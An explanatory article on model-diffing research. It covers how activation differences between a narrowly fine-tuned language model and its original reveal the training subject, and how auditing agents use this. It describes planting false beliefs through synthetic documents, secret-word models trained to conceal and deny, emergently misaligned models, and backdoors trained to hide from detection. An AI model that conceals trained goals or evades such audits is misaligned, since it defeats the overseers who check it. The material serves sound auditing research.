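# Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning in language model activations

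## What is narrow fine-tuning, and how is a fine-tuned model compared with its original?

Narrow fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on data limited to one subject, format or behaviour. Developers use it to make a general model better at a specific task. Safety researchers also use it to plant something odd in a model, such as a false belief or a strange preference, and then test whether their methods can find it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that the fine-tuned model differs internally from its original even when both read ordinary web text unrelated to the training subject, and that fairly simple tools can turn this difference into words that name the subject.

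### How a model represents text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Models can split the same word differently, so "constitution" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "const" and "itution", in another. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, it picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

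The model processes tokens through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to the vector at each position, using information from that position and the ones before it. The vector that leaves layer ℓ at position j is the residual activation, h(ℓ, j). It is called "residual" because each layer's output is added to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In the models discussed here, this vector has between one thousand and just over five thousand entries. Later tokens don't affect earlier positions, so the activation at the third token of a web page depends only on the first three tokens.

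A single entry of such a vector usually means little. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of models, mostly assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that stands for one concept, each f is the strength of that concept at the current token, and b is a constant. At any token, nearly all the f's are zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such directions from a large sample of activations.

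In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to offer hints about the word "smile" without ever saying it, and applied a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 dictionary entries to layer 32. The entry for "smile" was strongly active on many tokens of the model's reply, although the word appeared nowhere in it. So an activation can carry a concept that the text does not mention. The tool is far from reliable, though. Across a set of such models, each with its own secret word, the most active entry pointed to the right word at least once in ten replies for only 35% of the models.

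### What fine-tuning changes

A chat model has usually gone through two long stages of training before narrow fine-tuning. Pretraining on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues documents. Chat training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Here, "original model" means the model just before narrow fine-tuning, which in most cases is already a chat model.

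All of these stages work by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers in the matrices that each layer applies to its input. Training nudges the weights in small steps so that the training text becomes more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is much cheaper: it freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses

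W + BA

in place of W. The saving is large. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. With a rank of 8, B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, and the two together have 64,000 entries, or 0.4% of the full number. The rank also limits what the update can do, since whatever BA adds to the layer's output is a combination of at most eight directions. Cywiński and colleagues used rank 8 with a variant called QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at reduced precision. Most of the fine-tuned models that matter here come from some form of LoRA.

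### Why researchers plant quirks

Suppose an auditor reports that a commercial model has a hidden tendency to flatter rich users. Nobody can check that report against a complete, correct list of the model's hidden tendencies, because nobody has one. A report that finds nothing is even harder to judge, because the model may have no hidden tendencies or the auditor's method may be unable to find them.

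A quirk is a specific unusual belief, preference or behaviour that researchers train into a model. A model organism is a model with a known quirk, made so that researchers can test their methods on it. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice partly because they are convenient. Models with trained-in quirks may not be good stand-ins for models with naturally acquired faults, but researchers can check a method's results against the quirk they trained in.

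Cywiński and colleagues could compare methods for finding the hidden word in their 20 secret-word models because they knew the word they had trained into each one. Each model had a different word, and they scored a method by the share of models for which it produced the right word at least once in ten attempts. Asking the model outright scored 0%. Reading candidate words off the activations at layer 32, with five guesses per reply, scored 75%. The best method, which didn't use the model's internals, had a second language model guess the word from the first model's hints, and it scored 95%. The team reasonably played down this last result, because a model that conceals a harmful objective is unlikely to give hints about it.

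### The four families of model organisms

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested their methods on 33 model organisms from four families, whose training data look very different from one another.

The largest family of model organisms is trained on synthetic documents, using a technique that Rowan Wang and colleagues published earlier in 2025. A language model writes thousands of documents that all treat the same false claim as established fact, and the target model then trains on them as if they were additional pretraining text. The standard training set was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or around 20 million tokens on one topic. The cake-baking organism was trained on documents in which professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter cup of vanilla extract and move the finished cake directly to the freezer to cool. Because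 this advice is so bad, a model that repeats it almost certainly learned it from the planted documents.

The team planted four other sets of false facts in the same way. In one, Kansas voters approved the 2022 amendment against abortion rights, which they actually rejected. In another, advisers to the US drug regulator voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. In the third, the programmers' comment "ignore below" makes reviewers skip code. In the fourth, Roman concrete hardens by absorbing methane from the air.

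Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on topics the examples don't cover, a surprising effect that Jan Betley and colleagues named **emergent misalignment** in 2025. The organisms in this family come from Edward Turner and colleagues. One was trained on risky financial advice and became misaligned on topics unrelated to money. The others were trained on bad medical advice or on advice about extreme sports. A full description of such a model has to include both the narrow subject of its training data and the broader misalignment, which is the part that matters for safety.

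**Subliminal learning.** Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from data with no visible connection to it. In their experiment, a model with some preference generates number sequences, and a second copy of the same original model acquires the preference by training on them. The organism here was trained on number sequences and acquired a strong preference for cats. This family has only one organism because, according to Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, no other openly available model showed the trained preference reliably.

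The **Taboo** models are the secret-word models, named after the board game in which players describe a word they may not say. To make the training data, Cywiński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, write conversations of three to five turns in which an assistant gives hints and the user always either guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. They also checked the conversations for forbidden terms, so the secret word never occurs in the data. The model has to infer the word from hints about, for example, its etymology and common associations. It also learns to deny guesses and will not confirm even a correct one. The three words in the later study were "smile", "leaf" and "gold".

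The counts follow from combining quirks with original models:

| Family | Planted quirks | Original models | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 5 sets of false facts | Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | 3 kinds of harmful advice | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | 1 preference (cats) | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
| Taboo | 3 secret words | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |

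That makes 33 organisms on 7 models, which have between 1 billion (1B) and 32 billion (32B) parameters, or adjustable numbers. The paper's list of organisms gives the Llama 3.2 model as 8B, but its appendices give 1B, which must be right because Meta never released an 8B version.

Twenty of the 33 organisms contain implanted false facts, so any average over all of them mostly reflects that technique, while the results on subliminal learning come from a single model. The families also differ in how obvious the quirk is in the training data. A reader could tell what the cake documents were for after a few of them, but would find only numbers in the entire cat dataset.

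### From crosscoders to subtraction

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself has become a small field called model diffing. Researchers can't yet explain everything inside a large model, but fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so the changes it makes should be limited and easier to understand. Earlier studies partly supported this expectation, finding that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects abilities the model already has and that the weights stay close to their original values.

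In 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a more general tool, the crosscoder. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. The crosscoder learns one shared dictionary, with a single strength f for each concept at each token, but gives every concept two directions: one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. If a concept's direction has a substantial length in the fine-tuned model and a length of zero in the original, the natural reading is that fine-tuning created the concept. A simple score expresses this:

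Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖))

Here ‖d′‖ is the length of the direction in the fine-tuned model, and ‖d‖ is its length in the original. A score of 1 means that only the fine-tuned model has the concept, a score of 0 means that only the original has it, and a score near 0.5 means that both have it.

A crosscoder often assigns a concept to the fine-tuned model alone when the original model has it too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces this error to the training objective, which penalizes the length of every direction to keep the dictionary sparse. When a concept is present but weaker in the original model, training can shrink its direction there to zero, which makes the concept look new. The crosscoder can also build the concept from other dictionary entries on the original model's side, with the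 same result. The team compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found one of these errors in most of the 3,176 concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to the chat model alone.

They addressed this with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest concepts in each batch of text. With this change, most of the concepts that appeared to be new to the chat model were new, and many made sense to a human reader, including several about refusing requests and one for false information.

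Even the improved crosscoder needs a good deal of training before it yields anything. The later work on narrow fine-tuning went back to something much more basic, which is to subtract. Run the same text through both models, take the residual activations at the same layer and position, and compute

δ(ℓ, j) = h′(ℓ, j) − h(ℓ, j)

where h′ comes from the fine-tuned model and h from the original. This δ is the activation difference. If the original model produced (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) at some token and the fine-tuned model (2.1, −1.0, 1.5), the difference would be (0.1, 0.0, 1.0), and nearly all of the change would lie along the third axis. The subtraction makes sense only because the fine-tuned model started from the original's weights and did not move far, so that a given direction still means roughly the same thing in both. Two models trained separately from scratch would have no such common coordinates.

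Subtraction is cruder than a crosscoder because it gives a single vector, δ, that mixes all the effects of the training instead of separating them by concept. This may matter little for a model trained on only one subject. The Activation Difference Lens, a set of methods developed by Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, averages δ over many texts and translates the result into words.

Oddly, this works even on text unrelated to the training. The difference between the cake-baking model and its original points to baking at the third token of a random web page, as well as halfway through a recipe, where it would be expected. The web page has no recipe and hardly any context at that point, and representing cake there can only make the next token harder to predict. The reason this happens bears on the practical question of whether planted quirks are easy to find because auditing methods are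 good, or because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its subject in the activations that almost any method can detect.

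## How can unrelated text reveal what a model was fine-tuned on?

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) starts with 10,000 pieces of text from a general pretraining corpus. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the opening of each text and record the middle-layer residual activations for the first five tokens. They then subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses the middle layer because earlier work suggested that representations would be richest there.

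### Averaging out the text

If δᵢ(j) is the activation difference for text number i at token position j, the mean difference at that position is

δ̄(j) = (δ₁(j) + δ₂(j) + … + δ₁₀₀₀₀(j)) / 10,000

There is one such mean for each of the five positions, and the researchers analyze the five vectors separately.

Each difference can be split into a part that is the same for every text and a part that depends on the text. If one page opens with a council vote and another with a discount on shoes, their text-dependent parts point in different directions and mostly cancel in the average. If the text-dependent parts are independent of each other, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks their contribution about a hundredfold, while the shared part keeps its full length. The average δ̄(j) therefore estimates what fine-tuning adds to the activation regardless of the text.

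In some models, the input always starts with the same marker. Later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the activation at this first position is identical for all 10,000 texts, and any trace of fine-tuning there doesn't depend on the text.

The mean difference is still only a list of a thousand or more numbers. ADL has three ways of turning it into words.

### The logit lens

The simplest is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. When a model predicts a token in the ordinary way, it takes the activation from the last layer, normalizes it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with a vector from the middle of the model:

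p = softmax(W · norm(δ̄(j)))

Tokens whose rows point in roughly the same direction as δ̄(j) rank highest. The normalization divides the vector by its own size, so a small difference and a large one in the same direction produce the same list.

Applying the logit lens to a middle layer skips the second half of the model, which could make its output unreliable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layer has to store concepts along the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. The skipped layers can rotate, amplify and mix the information before it gets there. The paper cites earlier work in which the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and failed completely on the BLOOM and OPT model families.

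A newer tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, tries to correct for this by estimating what the skipped layers do. If one changes an activation slightly, the final activations change too, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes how. Averaging it over many positions in ordinary text gives a single matrix J for the layer, and the readout becomes

p = softmax(W · norm(J · δ̄(j)))

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J leaves every vector unchanged. To compare the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They checked how high a word naming the behavior ranked in ADL's lists. The word ranked higher with the J-lens than with the logit lens when the backdoor produced a fixed reply or worked a topic into normal answers, but the J-lens did not help with a backdoor that made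 the model comply with harmful requests. These results come from one model, but they suggest that using the cruder logit lens is not ADL's main problem.

### Patchscope

Patchscope, from Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), lets the model's own later layers interpret the vector. The fine-tuned model reads a prompt that sets up a pattern of repetition:

man → man
1135 → 1135
hello → hello
?

At the final question mark, the researchers replace the middle-layer activation with λδ̄(j), where λ sets the vector's strength. The remaining layers process this vector as if the model had computed it there, and the researchers record which tokens the model predicts next. The prompt's pattern encourages the model to name whatever the last position stands for. The prompt stops at the question mark because, when another arrow is added to invite the model to fill in the copy, the model almost always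 predicts a question mark.

The example words in the prompt affect the results, so a prompt that contains "bear" may produce "bear". The researchers therefore run three versions, with the words "man, 1135, hello", "bear, 42, blue" and "921, target, anna", and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 in all three. This is a loose filter for vocabularies of 128,000 tokens or more, but it makes a word that scores well only because of one prompt less likely to get through.

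The strength λ also matters. The researchers first scale δ̄(j) to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, excluding the first three tokens because their activations are often abnormally long. They then try 30 values of λ between 0.5 and 200. A language model, gpt-5-mini, compares the resulting token lists in three batches of ten and picks the strength in each batch that gives the largest set of tokens with a coherent meaning. It then chooses among the three winners.

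### Steering

The third readout produces whole sentences. The researchers again scale δ̄(j) to the length of a typical activation, then add αδ̄(j) to the fine-tuned model's activation at every token position while it writes an answer. The factor α sets the strength. If it is too small, it has little effect, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish.

The researchers search for the greatest steering strength that still gives coherent text by repeatedly halving the range between 0 and 100. At each step, the model writes ten answers to a prompt, such as a request for a story, and a smaller grader, gpt-5-nano, judges them. The strength passes if at least eight of the ten are coherent. The researchers repeat the search over a narrower range with two more prompts and average the three strengths. The steered model then answers 20 everyday prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

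All three readouts discard the length of the mean difference, so ADL can show which direction fine-tuning pushed the activations, but not how far.

### From vector to words: cats, stocks and cakes

One of the 20 prompts asks for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The answers to this prompt and the Patchscope tokens show what the method recovers.

The cat-loving model was fine-tuned only on number sequences. Patchscope assigns a 95% probability to an arrow, which comes next in the prompt's pattern, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" are also in the top ten, each at around 1% or less. Under steering, the model writes "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving" instead of the joke. So the vector points to the model's acquired preference for cats, which nobody could have found by reading the training data.

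For the model trained on risky financial advice, the first five tokens are "stocks" (6.4%), "these" (3.6%), "options" (3.1%), "investments" (2.9%) and "high" (2.8%). The steered answer opens with "Triple the risk to make returns?" and then recommends high-growth stocks. The tokens alone would fit a model trained on any financial advice, sound or unsound, and only the steered text reveals the preference for risky investments. Neither the tokens nor the steered text shows the broader misalignment that the same training caused.

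The cake-baking example uses Gemma 3 1B. "Culinary" gets 52% and the Korean word for "you" gets 40%. The next tokens, far behind, are "masterful", "culinary" without the capital, and the Korean words for "art" and "science". Instead of the joke, the steered model produces what looks like the title of a technical document, "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". These results reflect the subject and even the pompous tone of the training documents, but the tokens contain none of the false claims. A model trained on 40,000 documents of good baking advice would presumably give a similar list.

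For every backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two signals that had seemed to detect the backdoor also appeared in the control. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original shows what the fine-tuning was about, but that isn't enough to show that something is wrong with the model.

### How many of the words are relevant

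Three good examples are weak evidence, since the researchers could have picked them from many. Their main measure is token relevance, the share of the top 20 tokens that relate to the training. A grader, again gpt-5-mini, receives a description of the fine-tuning objective and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English words. It marks each token as relevant or not three times, with the tokens in a different order each time, and a token counts only if it is marked relevant every time. The reported score is the highest across the five positions.

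With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens are relevant, depending on the family of organisms and the model. The researchers found far fewer relevant tokens when they computed the same measure for each model's activations alone, averaged by position without any subtraction. The fine-tuned model's activations must contain whatever the training added, but they also contain much that both models share, which subtraction removes. The logit lens also surfaces relevant tokens, though fewer than Patchscope.

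The chart of these results leaves out the organisms trained on the "ignore below" comment because Patchscope yields many code tokens at the start marker, and these inflate the relevance score of a quirk about programming. So a high score can occasionally reflect something the model does even without the fine-tuning.

To score the steered text, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors with similar directions. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

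cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no similarity. The reported score is the average over pairs, each made of one steered answer and one of 500 samples from the training data. Steered answers were much closer to the training data than unsteered answers to the same prompts were. The comparison leaves out the cat-loving model because its training data consists of lists of numbers, which prose about cats does not resemble, however well it expresses what the model learned.

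### Does the layer or the position matter?

The team repeated the analysis at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using three of the sets of false facts. Token relevance rises with depth through the last layer. Steering works best at the middle layer and gets worse after it, presumably because few layers remain to turn the steering into text about the topic. The middle layer is a compromise between token relevance and steering, and the researchers suspect that a somewhat deeper layer might do better.

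Activations at the last layer go straight to the unembedding matrix, so a difference between them amounts roughly to a difference between predictions. The result at that layer therefore implies that the cake-baking model gives culinary words some extra probability even after the first few words of a random web page. Someone who can see the model's output probabilities could then find the trace without access to its internals. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that simply comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on their unmodified backdoors.

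The team extended the analysis from 5 tokens to 128 for the false-fact organisms on three small models. The most informative position varies between models and organisms, and later positions generally carry less information, though still some. The trace's persistence is evidence that ADL does not depend solely on the strange activations that many models have on the first few tokens of a text. Why the trace weakens is less clear. A plausible explanation is that after 100 tokens about shoes, the text provides good evidence about what comes next, so a general bias towards cake has less effect on the model's predictions.

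### Can the relevance scores be trusted?

A grader who already knows what a model was fine-tuned on will tend to see signs of it in a list of words. If the grader knows the topic was risky investments, they may count "high" as relevant, and if it was professional baking, they may count "masterful". An auditor who has only the list would have no particular reason to notice either word.

The comparison with plain activations partly addresses this problem, because the same grader judges those tokens using the same description of the objective. A grader that was merely generous would be generous to both sets of tokens. But the score measures only whether the list contains words related to the subject, not whether somebody could work out the subject from the list. To test that, the team also asked a language model agent to name the subject without being told it.

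Reporting the best of five positions also raises the scores a little. If the grader called one token in twenty relevant by chance, a list of 20 would contain one relevant token on average, and the best of five independent lists would contain about two. This inflation can't explain scores of 4 to 16 relevant tokens, although it makes the low end less impressive. It also raises the scores for the plain activations.

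How much depends on the choice of grader? The team reran the relevance test with two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on nearly all the organisms. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, defined as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The three graders scored 0.65 on Klaus Krippendorff's measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is a mediocre result, since Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data below 0.667. gpt-5-mini, the grader used for the main results, accepted the most tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest.

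The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the comparison between the activation difference and the plain activations is more reliable. With all three graders, the difference yields many more relevant tokens. In the team's statistical model, the source of the vector predicts relevance more strongly than any other factor, including the grader.

The choice of λ for Patchscope is less reliable. When three graders chose among the 30 strengths, their choices correlated at only 0.46 to 0.65, with an alpha of 0.55. The team attributes this to the vague instruction to pick the most coherent set of tokens. No grader consistently preferred higher or lower strengths, so the team did not recompute token relevance with the other graders' choices. But two graders can agree on average and still pick quite different lists for the same organism, and nobody has checked how much this would change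 the relevance scores. Agreement was much higher on whether steered text is coherent, with a correlation of 0.93 between the strengths that two graders allowed.

### What a very strong push can show

Steering raises a different difficulty, the size of the added vector. At α = 1, the vector added at every position is already as long as a typical activation. If the real mean difference were a tenth of that length, the added vector would be ten times as large as the change that fine-tuning made. It isn't obvious what we can learn about the unsteered model from its behavior under such strong steering.

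In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this for another kind of steering vector. They gave a model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled version of the prompt paired the words with the wrong translations. A suitable vector, built from averages over correct prompts, can push the model back towards the right answer on a shuffled prompt. The natural explanation is that the vector restores the internal state the correct prompt would have produced.

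If so, copying in the activation from the correct prompt should work just as well, and the vector should still work when shortened to the length of the natural difference between the two activations. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this difference in Qwen2.5 7B and 26 times as long in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows each intervention's effect on the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the effect of copying in the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

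| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen2.5 7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, this layer only | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector, full length | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector, natural length | 1% | 2% |
| Vector for a different task, full length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, full length | 18% | −32% |

Both predictions failed. The models also differed in how much the direction mattered. In Llama only the right vector worked, while in Qwen a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well as the right one.

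The same researchers also gave an example of better evidence. They trained a model to write down the state of a small puzzle as it changed, then altered the hidden representation of one entry without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. When the researchers changed the move, the result changed to match, so the model was computing with the altered value.

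When ADL's steering makes a model write about cakes, this shows that the direction is related to cakes. It doesn't show that the model was close to writing about cakes while it read a web page, or that the difference has a noticeable effect at its natural size. Testing for such an effect requires removing the difference from the fine-tuned model and measuring how its predictions change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports a separate experiment that did this on false-fact organisms. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their training documents, so the difference does have an effect at its natural size, at least on those documents.

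A more basic objection is that steering the fine-tuned model with any large vector might make it write about the subject it was just trained on. The steering baselines, unsteered answers and ordinary chat data, can't rule this out. Steering with a different vector of the same length would be a better test, as would steering the original model with δ̄. The token results make the objection less likely. Patchscope finds few relevant tokens when it is given the fine-tuned model's plain activations, so the model doesn't name its training subject in response to just any vector, and the logit lens doesn't alter the model's activations at all.

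Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model, and added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas ADL adds its vector at every token. Their numbers therefore don't apply to ADL, but in both cases a vector can contain information about a subject without the model using that vector, at its normal size, to compute anything. ADL's readouts are evidence that its vector contains such information.

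### When ordinary text holds no trace

ADL can read only what fine-tuning changes on ordinary text, and training can suppress that change. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor, adding a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. The words that named the backdoor then fell far down ADL's lists, and decoding with a refined J-lens did not move them back up. Their best method for comparing the two models' weights, which needs no text to find the difference, was mostly unaffected.

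## How much do the traces help an auditor?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether an auditor could work out a model's training subject from ADL's results, using a language model as the auditor.

### What the agent received

The agent was GPT-5 on its medium thinking setting. The first message it received contained the top 20 tokens from Patchscope and from the logit lens at each of the five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 everyday prompts, with each answer cut off at 200 characters. The agent had to form hypotheses from this material, test them by questioning the models, revise them, and then write a detailed description of what the fine-tuning was for. It was warned that some behaviors might be subtle or hidden but was given no hint about the subject.

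The researchers limited how many queries the agents could make. Each query sent one prompt to both the original and the fine-tuned model and returned both answers, with no follow-up in the same conversation. The agents with ADL results had either no queries or five.

The comparison agents, which the researchers call black-box agents, worked under nearly the same instructions but saw no ADL results or anything else derived from the activations. They received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could make 0, 5 or 50 queries. These queries also went to both models, so the agents could compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original's.

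ADL requires a good deal of computation even when the agent makes "no queries". Before the agent starts, ADL automatically generates, among other things, about 200 answers at each position to find a steering strength. None of this work requires a guess about the subject of the fine-tuning.

### How the grades work

A second model, gpt-5-mini, graded each description from 1 to 5, using the true objective and a rubric for that family of organisms. A 1 means nothing in the description is correct.

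For the cake-baking organism, an agent earns a 2 by saying that the training was about baking cakes. Higher grades require the agent to give specific false claims from the training documents, such as the 450°F oven. Each set of false facts has 5 to 15 of these key claims. In one example from the paper, the agent described the cake model as tuned for "technical culinary instruction", with recipes, scientific cooking terms and "thermal techniques" appearing in all the steered text. The grader gave this a 3, which looks a little generous because the published extract of the description contains none of the false claims. Someone who read the extract would know to ask the model about baking, but not that its advice was bad.

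The criteria for each grade differ in other families. For a model trained on harmful advice, the agent gets a 2 for identifying either the topic or the fact that the advice is bad, and the top grades also require it to identify the general misalignment. For the cat-loving model, the agent gets a 5 only if it says that the model learned to love cats. For a Taboo model, a rough association with the secret word is enough for a 2, but a 5 requires the agent to identify both the word and the guessing game.

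### What the agents found

Each agent investigated each organism five times, and the researchers averaged the five grades. The table shows the share of the 33 organisms that reached each grade.

| Agent | Queries | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With ADL and five queries, the agent identified the broad subject of all but three organisms. Removing the queries reduced its performance surprisingly little, so most of the useful information was already in the tokens and the steered text. The agent recognized the love of cats without any queries. For the models trained on harmful advice, it reliably detected the bad data or odd behavior without queries in three of six cases.

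The details were much harder to identify, as the cake readouts had suggested. Even the best agent reached a 4 on fewer than a third of the organisms. Five single questions are also few for working out up to 15 claims, even when the agent knows the topic.

The 1% in the last row is odd, because one organism out of 33 would be 3%. It may be a share of the 165 individual runs in each setting, which would mean one or two runs succeeded. The paper's abstract describes the ADL agent as over 30 times better at identifying specific details, apparently by dividing 30% by this 1%. That ratio is unstable because its denominator is so small, and the comparison of 91% with 39% is much more reliable.

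### Does the result depend on the agent or the grader?

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as graders. Each grader scored every description three times. They then fitted a Bayesian regression to the individual grades to estimate the effect of each feature of the setup with the others held constant.

Grades have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. An ordered logistic regression allows for this by placing a separate cutoff c between each pair of neighboring grades:

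log( P(grade > k) / P(grade ≤ k) ) = η − c(k), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here η is the sum of separate effects for access to ADL, the number of queries, the investigated model, the agent, the grader, the pairing of agent and grader, and the family of organisms. A positive effect raises the odds of passing every cutoff by the same factor, and an effect of 0.7 would roughly double them. The Bayesian fit gives each effect a range of plausible values, and the researchers treat an effect as credible only when its 95% range excludes zero.

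Access to ADL had the largest positive effect, and each increase in the number of queries also helped. The two agents did not differ credibly, nor did the three graders. Among the investigated models, only Gemma 2 9B stood out, with slightly lower grades. In a further test with a weaker agent, the gap between ADL and black-box access was wider. This may be because ADL provides some of the information that a stronger agent could get by asking better questions.

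The graders agreed more on full descriptions than on the relevance of single tokens, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 compared with 0.65. A full description is easier to judge than an isolated word such as "high". But all three graders used the same rubrics, so they could agree even if the rubrics were too lenient.

The researchers also checked whether the agent needed all five token positions by giving it the results from one position at a time, using the false-fact organisms in three small models. The grades were about the same across the first few positions. They varied more further into the text, but the agent could still learn something about the subject there.

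### Comparing with the pretrained base model

So far, the auditor has been able to compare the narrowly fine-tuned model with the exact model it was trained from. Outside a laboratory, the auditor may not have that earlier model. A developer might release a pretrained base model and a finished chat model but no version in between.

In that case, the auditor can still subtract the pretrained base model's activations, but the difference then has two parts:

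h′ − h(base) = (h′ − h(chat)) + (h(chat) − h(base))

The first part is the effect of the narrow fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of the chat training before it. Chat training changes a model far more than training on a few false facts about cakes does, so one might expect the second part to obscure the first.

The agent's grades were not significantly different when the base model, from before chat training, replaced the proper reference. This test covered all five sets of false facts on Qwen3 1.7B and the small Llama 3.2 model. The trace did become weaker in the token and steering measures, and ten organisms are too few to rule out a modest loss in the grades. Still, the agent could name the subject of the narrow fine-tuning even though the comparison also included everything the chat training had changed.

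The researchers compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge when it learns something new, and suggest that the narrow objective dominates the signal from chat training. Another possible explanation is that chat training covers so many subjects that its average effect doesn't correspond to any topic a list of words could name, which would leave cakes as the only recognizable topic in the list. The agent experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, an imperfect reference model may be good enough for an auditor.

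### Easy with activations, hard with chat

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model and can read their activations can find these planted quirks easily, but most are hard to find through chat alone. Access to the original model doesn't explain this difference by itself, because the black-box agents could question it too.

This is probably because most of these quirks appear only when someone raises the right subject. A model fine-tuned on cake baking writes a normal joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. To catch it in conversation, the auditor has to think to ask about cakes, and 50 questions can cover only a few of the subjects a language model can discuss. ADL doesn't depend on asking about the right subject, because the trace is present in the model's activations on any text.

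Taboo is the exception. The black-box agents did very well on these organisms because the models keep offering hints, so chatting with them is enough to see that they were trained to play a guessing game. The Taboo results therefore raise the black-box agents' average above their performance on the other quirks.

A more systematic comparison of answers might do better than an agent asking 50 questions. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding behavioral differences between models. In one, a language model describes the differences in plain language, and in the other, a sparse autoencoder identifies features that differ. An improved version of the plain-language method performed about as well as the sparse autoencoder and usually found more abstract differences. The comparison covered general behavior and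 did not include ADL, but it suggests that auditors may be able to learn more from outputs than the black-box scores indicate.

### Does ADL work as well on other organisms?

ADL did poorly on the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to stay hidden on ordinary text, but a broader test suggests it can also do poorly when nobody has tried to hide the trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms on two small models, OLMo2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three quirks: a preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions, and false facts about cakes, partly from the same data as the earlier cake organisms.

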